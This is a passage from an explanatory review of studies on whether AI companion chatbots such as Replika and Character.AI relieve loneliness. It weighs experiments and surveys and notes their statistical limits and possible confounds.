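The researchers concluded that the AI companion relieved loneliness as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. The groups were too small to establish either conclusion firmly on this measure. The drop in loneliness differed by only 0.4 points between the AI companion and the person, but a rough calculation from the averages and test statistics gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, as large as the drop itself. The AI companion's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5.

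The person in this experiment was another online worker, whom the participant had never met. The chatbot had about the same effect as a conversation with a stranger, which does not show a supernormal response. A close friend might have had a larger effect.

A second experiment lasted a week. The 314 people who completed it with a companion chatted for 15 minutes a day, while a comparison group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. This drop was reliable every day, including the seventh, so novelty alone cannot explain it.

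Each conversation lowered loneliness by about 6 points, but most of that relief was gone by the next session, and scores fell by only about a point from one day to the next. Loneliness fell at least as fast in the comparison group, which had no chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have felt cared for because they were asked questions every day.

To test which features of the companion mattered, the team then gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no reliable difference. When asked how heard the chatbot made them feel, participants rated the companion 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard statistically accounted for more of the drop in loneliness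 than how competently the chatbots conversed.

This supports the idea that people respond to attentiveness as a social cue. However, the researchers had instructed the assistant to avoid personal interaction, which made it colder than most commercial assistants. The difference between a dedicated companion app and an ordinary chatbot is therefore probably smaller than it was in the experiment.

People who answer the same questions twice within half an hour may guess what the researchers hope to find, so the team asked another 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the limited chatbot. The published article also reports that neither distraction nor the chance to disclose personal matters fully explains the relief. The researchers limit their claim to momentary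 loneliness, "at least at the time scales of a day and a week", in a passage that the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes.

### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested for a more lasting change. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games controlled for the effort of typing on a phone every day. At four points, participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and a social health questionnaire that covered belonging and satisfaction with their relationships.

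The two groups did not reliably differ in loneliness or social health at any point. This is evidence against a large benefit or a large harm, but only 155 people finished the trial, and one that small could easily miss a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' much larger British trial also found no benefit to psychological or social health, although it compared warm chatbots with cold ones.

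The groups did differ in how strongly they agreed that they wanted someone to talk to, or needed support or company. After one week and again after two, the Replika group scored about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the other group. The gap had closed by the end of the third week. If Replika had been satisfying the need for company, its users would probably have scored lower. The chatbot may have made people want more contact, which could be good for them if they then sought out friends, but the statements did not specify whether they wanted a person or a chatbot.

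Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika reported greater benefits to their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score reliably higher on the social health questionnaire. A survey that asks users whether a companion has improved their social lives may therefore find benefits that other measures do not.

A longer study, described by PsyPost, had more favourable results. People who interacted with Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The comparison group had access to counselling and health education, and their teachers were encouraged to talk to them more, so the study compared Replika with other support. The groups began with similar loneliness scores but may have differed in other ways, such as how keen they were to make friends.

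### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* offers the most direct comparison between AI company and human company over more than one session. Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, messaged a chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The team designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would.

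UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a peer were less lonely on day 15. Messaging the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, although students reported less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after journaling. This fits De Freitas's results, since a conversation can improve someone's mood for the evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

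Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did but did not outperform them, which suggests that people need more than empathy from company. Students were more likely to return a human partner's support, and Li suggests that caring for someone else makes people feel that they matter. With a chatbot, she said, "you never have the chance to give something back". The trial did not vary how much support students gave, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

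The conditions differed in more than whether the partner was human. Unlike Sam, a fellow first-year was going through the same upheaval, knew the same campus and could become a friend in person. Students may have benefited from talking to someone in the same circumstances, or from gaining an acquaintance. To isolate the effect of having a human partner, researchers could pair students with people of another age in a distant city, or tell some students that Sam's messages came from a person.

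The objection matters a good deal for explaining the result, but less for deciding whether a chatbot can replace human company, because shared circumstances and the prospect of meeting are part of what people ordinarily get from one another, and a chatbot offers neither. The comparison with the journal was also uneven, since writing one sentence takes far less time than having a conversation. This favoured Sam, so its failure to beat the journal is more informative, although groups of about 100 could have been too small to reveal a small benefit.

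After the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue the routine, followed by those with Sam and then those with a journal. Some may have kept texting out of politeness. Even so, this ranking is not what one would expect if Sam's extra empathy made it a supernormal stimulus for these students.

The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, cautioned that university students have many chances to meet people. A chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. Li's trial also provided no evidence that Sam made anyone lonelier.

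### Does loneliness lead to AI use, or the reverse?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or both. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunn and Dunigan Folk surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first.

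The link between chatbot use and loneliness depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not reliably predict a later loss of connection.

Together, these results suggest a vicious circle in which loneliness drives people to chatbots and the chatbots make them lonelier, but the evidence for each effect comes from a different measure. The single question may detect short-lived feelings that a broad scale misses, or its result may be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

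Something else could also cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness. For example, someone whose relationship is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel lonely by June, when their partner moves out. The chatbot use would come before the loneliness without causing it. According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn propose that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

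*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who used AI companions with similar people and compared how the two groups' posts changed over time. The companion users' posts came to express more emotion and focus more on other people, but also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The companions may have worsened users' distress, or confiding in a chatbot may have made users more willing to write about distress they already felt.

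### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for company and how much they confided in them.

People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and those who used them more at that point had slightly lower wellbeing. These indirect associations between initial use and later wellbeing were between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations. Initial use did not directly predict wellbeing a year later.

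The study also estimated an indirect association between use and wellbeing through time spent with other people. At the follow-up, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. The indirect association is the product of these two numbers, roughly −0.02 standard deviations, which would move somebody from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile.

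Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, but their estimates do not clearly support "mainly". After they accounted for contact, intensive use had a direct association with wellbeing of −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect association through reduced contact. The direct association was not statistically significant, but that does not show it is zero. If these estimates are taken at face value, reduced contact explains less than a third of the total association.

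They measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. The figures would therefore look much the same if people had lost touch with friends first and then turned to chatbots. The wellbeing scale also includes questions about loneliness, belonging and support, which accounts for part of the link between wellbeing and time with other people.

Nearly 63 per cent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the survey platform. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot account for differences they did not measure. Participants were not randomly assigned to use or avoid Character.AI, so the study cannot establish that the chatbots lowered anyone's wellbeing.

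About a quarter of those who returned, 108 people, had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

Commentators often compare AI company with junk food. The Association for Psychological Science headlined an article on Folk and Dunn's work *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that Zhang calls it a "social snack". The comparison suggests that chatbots could reduce people's desire for human company, as a snack can spoil an appetite for dinner. But potato chips supply energy, whereas the worry about chatbots is that they supply too little of what people seek from company.

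### Differences between users

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They applied it to 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, and found five groups. The groups differed in how useful, enriching and close people found the AI, how much they felt in tune with it and whether they thought it had feelings. The table gives each group's average loneliness and its sense of closeness and care from using the AI, both on seven-point scales:

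| Group | Share of users | Closeness and care | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats AI as an object | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged, practical | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral, practical | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Casually intimate | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Group membership explained 34 per cent of the variation in closeness and care but only 4 per cent in loneliness. People can evidently feel cared for by a chatbot and still be about as lonely as other users. Some of the 34 per cent is to be expected, however, because the researchers formed the groups partly from questions about closeness to the AI.

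The closely bonded users were the least lonely, contrary to the expectation that attachment to AI goes with isolation. But there were only about 30 of them, and they were surveyed only once, so the reason is unclear. Their companions may have helped them, or sociable people may bond easily with AI. Lonely users who got nothing from a close bond may also have quit before the survey. Even the closely bonded users were, on average, undecided about whether the AI could feel anything, so a strong bond does not seem to require believing that a chatbot is conscious.

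The American broadcaster KRDO reports on a study of young people in which feeling like a burden to others and feeling unable to be oneself predicted dependent AI use better than loneliness or number of friends. The latter two barely predicted it, so loneliness may not be what makes people dependent on AI. A chatbot suits someone who feels like a burden because nobody can burden it, and a person with many friends could feel the same attraction.

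Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), published by 404 Media, reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup stressed that the survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to AI, using AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the link.

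Most of these young users have at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93 per cent of everyone surveyed had one, so even if all the remaining 7 per cent used AI companions, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friend. In most countries, middling was the most common rating users gave their AI companionship. Opinions varied widely, with almost half of users in Australia rating it highly, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

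The survey also found that young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. But young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness.

### Whether AI company fails to meet a social need

The fourth part of the four-part test depends on which need is meant. Chatbots often relieve loneliness for an evening. The clearest evidence that they fail to reduce it lastingly comes from Li's trial, a single study of one chatbot, in which contact with a fellow student reduced new students' loneliness over two weeks and the chatbot did not.

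Loneliness presumably evolved because it sent people back to others who could feed, protect and help them. Relief from loneliness would then be a sign that people have this support, as fullness is a sign that they have eaten. A chatbot could relieve loneliness without providing the support, so even a contented user could still lack help they need. None of these studies recorded how much practical help people received from others, so they don't show how often this happens.

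Even if AI companions fail to meet a need, they may not make people worse off. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, but most participants had used it mainly for work. Without a chatbot, someone who has no one to text may spend the evening doing nothing, and in De Freitas's experiment 15 minutes of doing nothing made people lonelier.

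A trial could test the claim in isolated adults, for whom it matters most. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced loneliness with empathetic telephone calls of about ten minutes. Researchers could offer some people such calls, some a companion chatbot and some neither, and continue for a year. They could ask about loneliness at random times of day instead of right after a conversation, and record who, if anyone, helped when a participant needed a lift to hospital.
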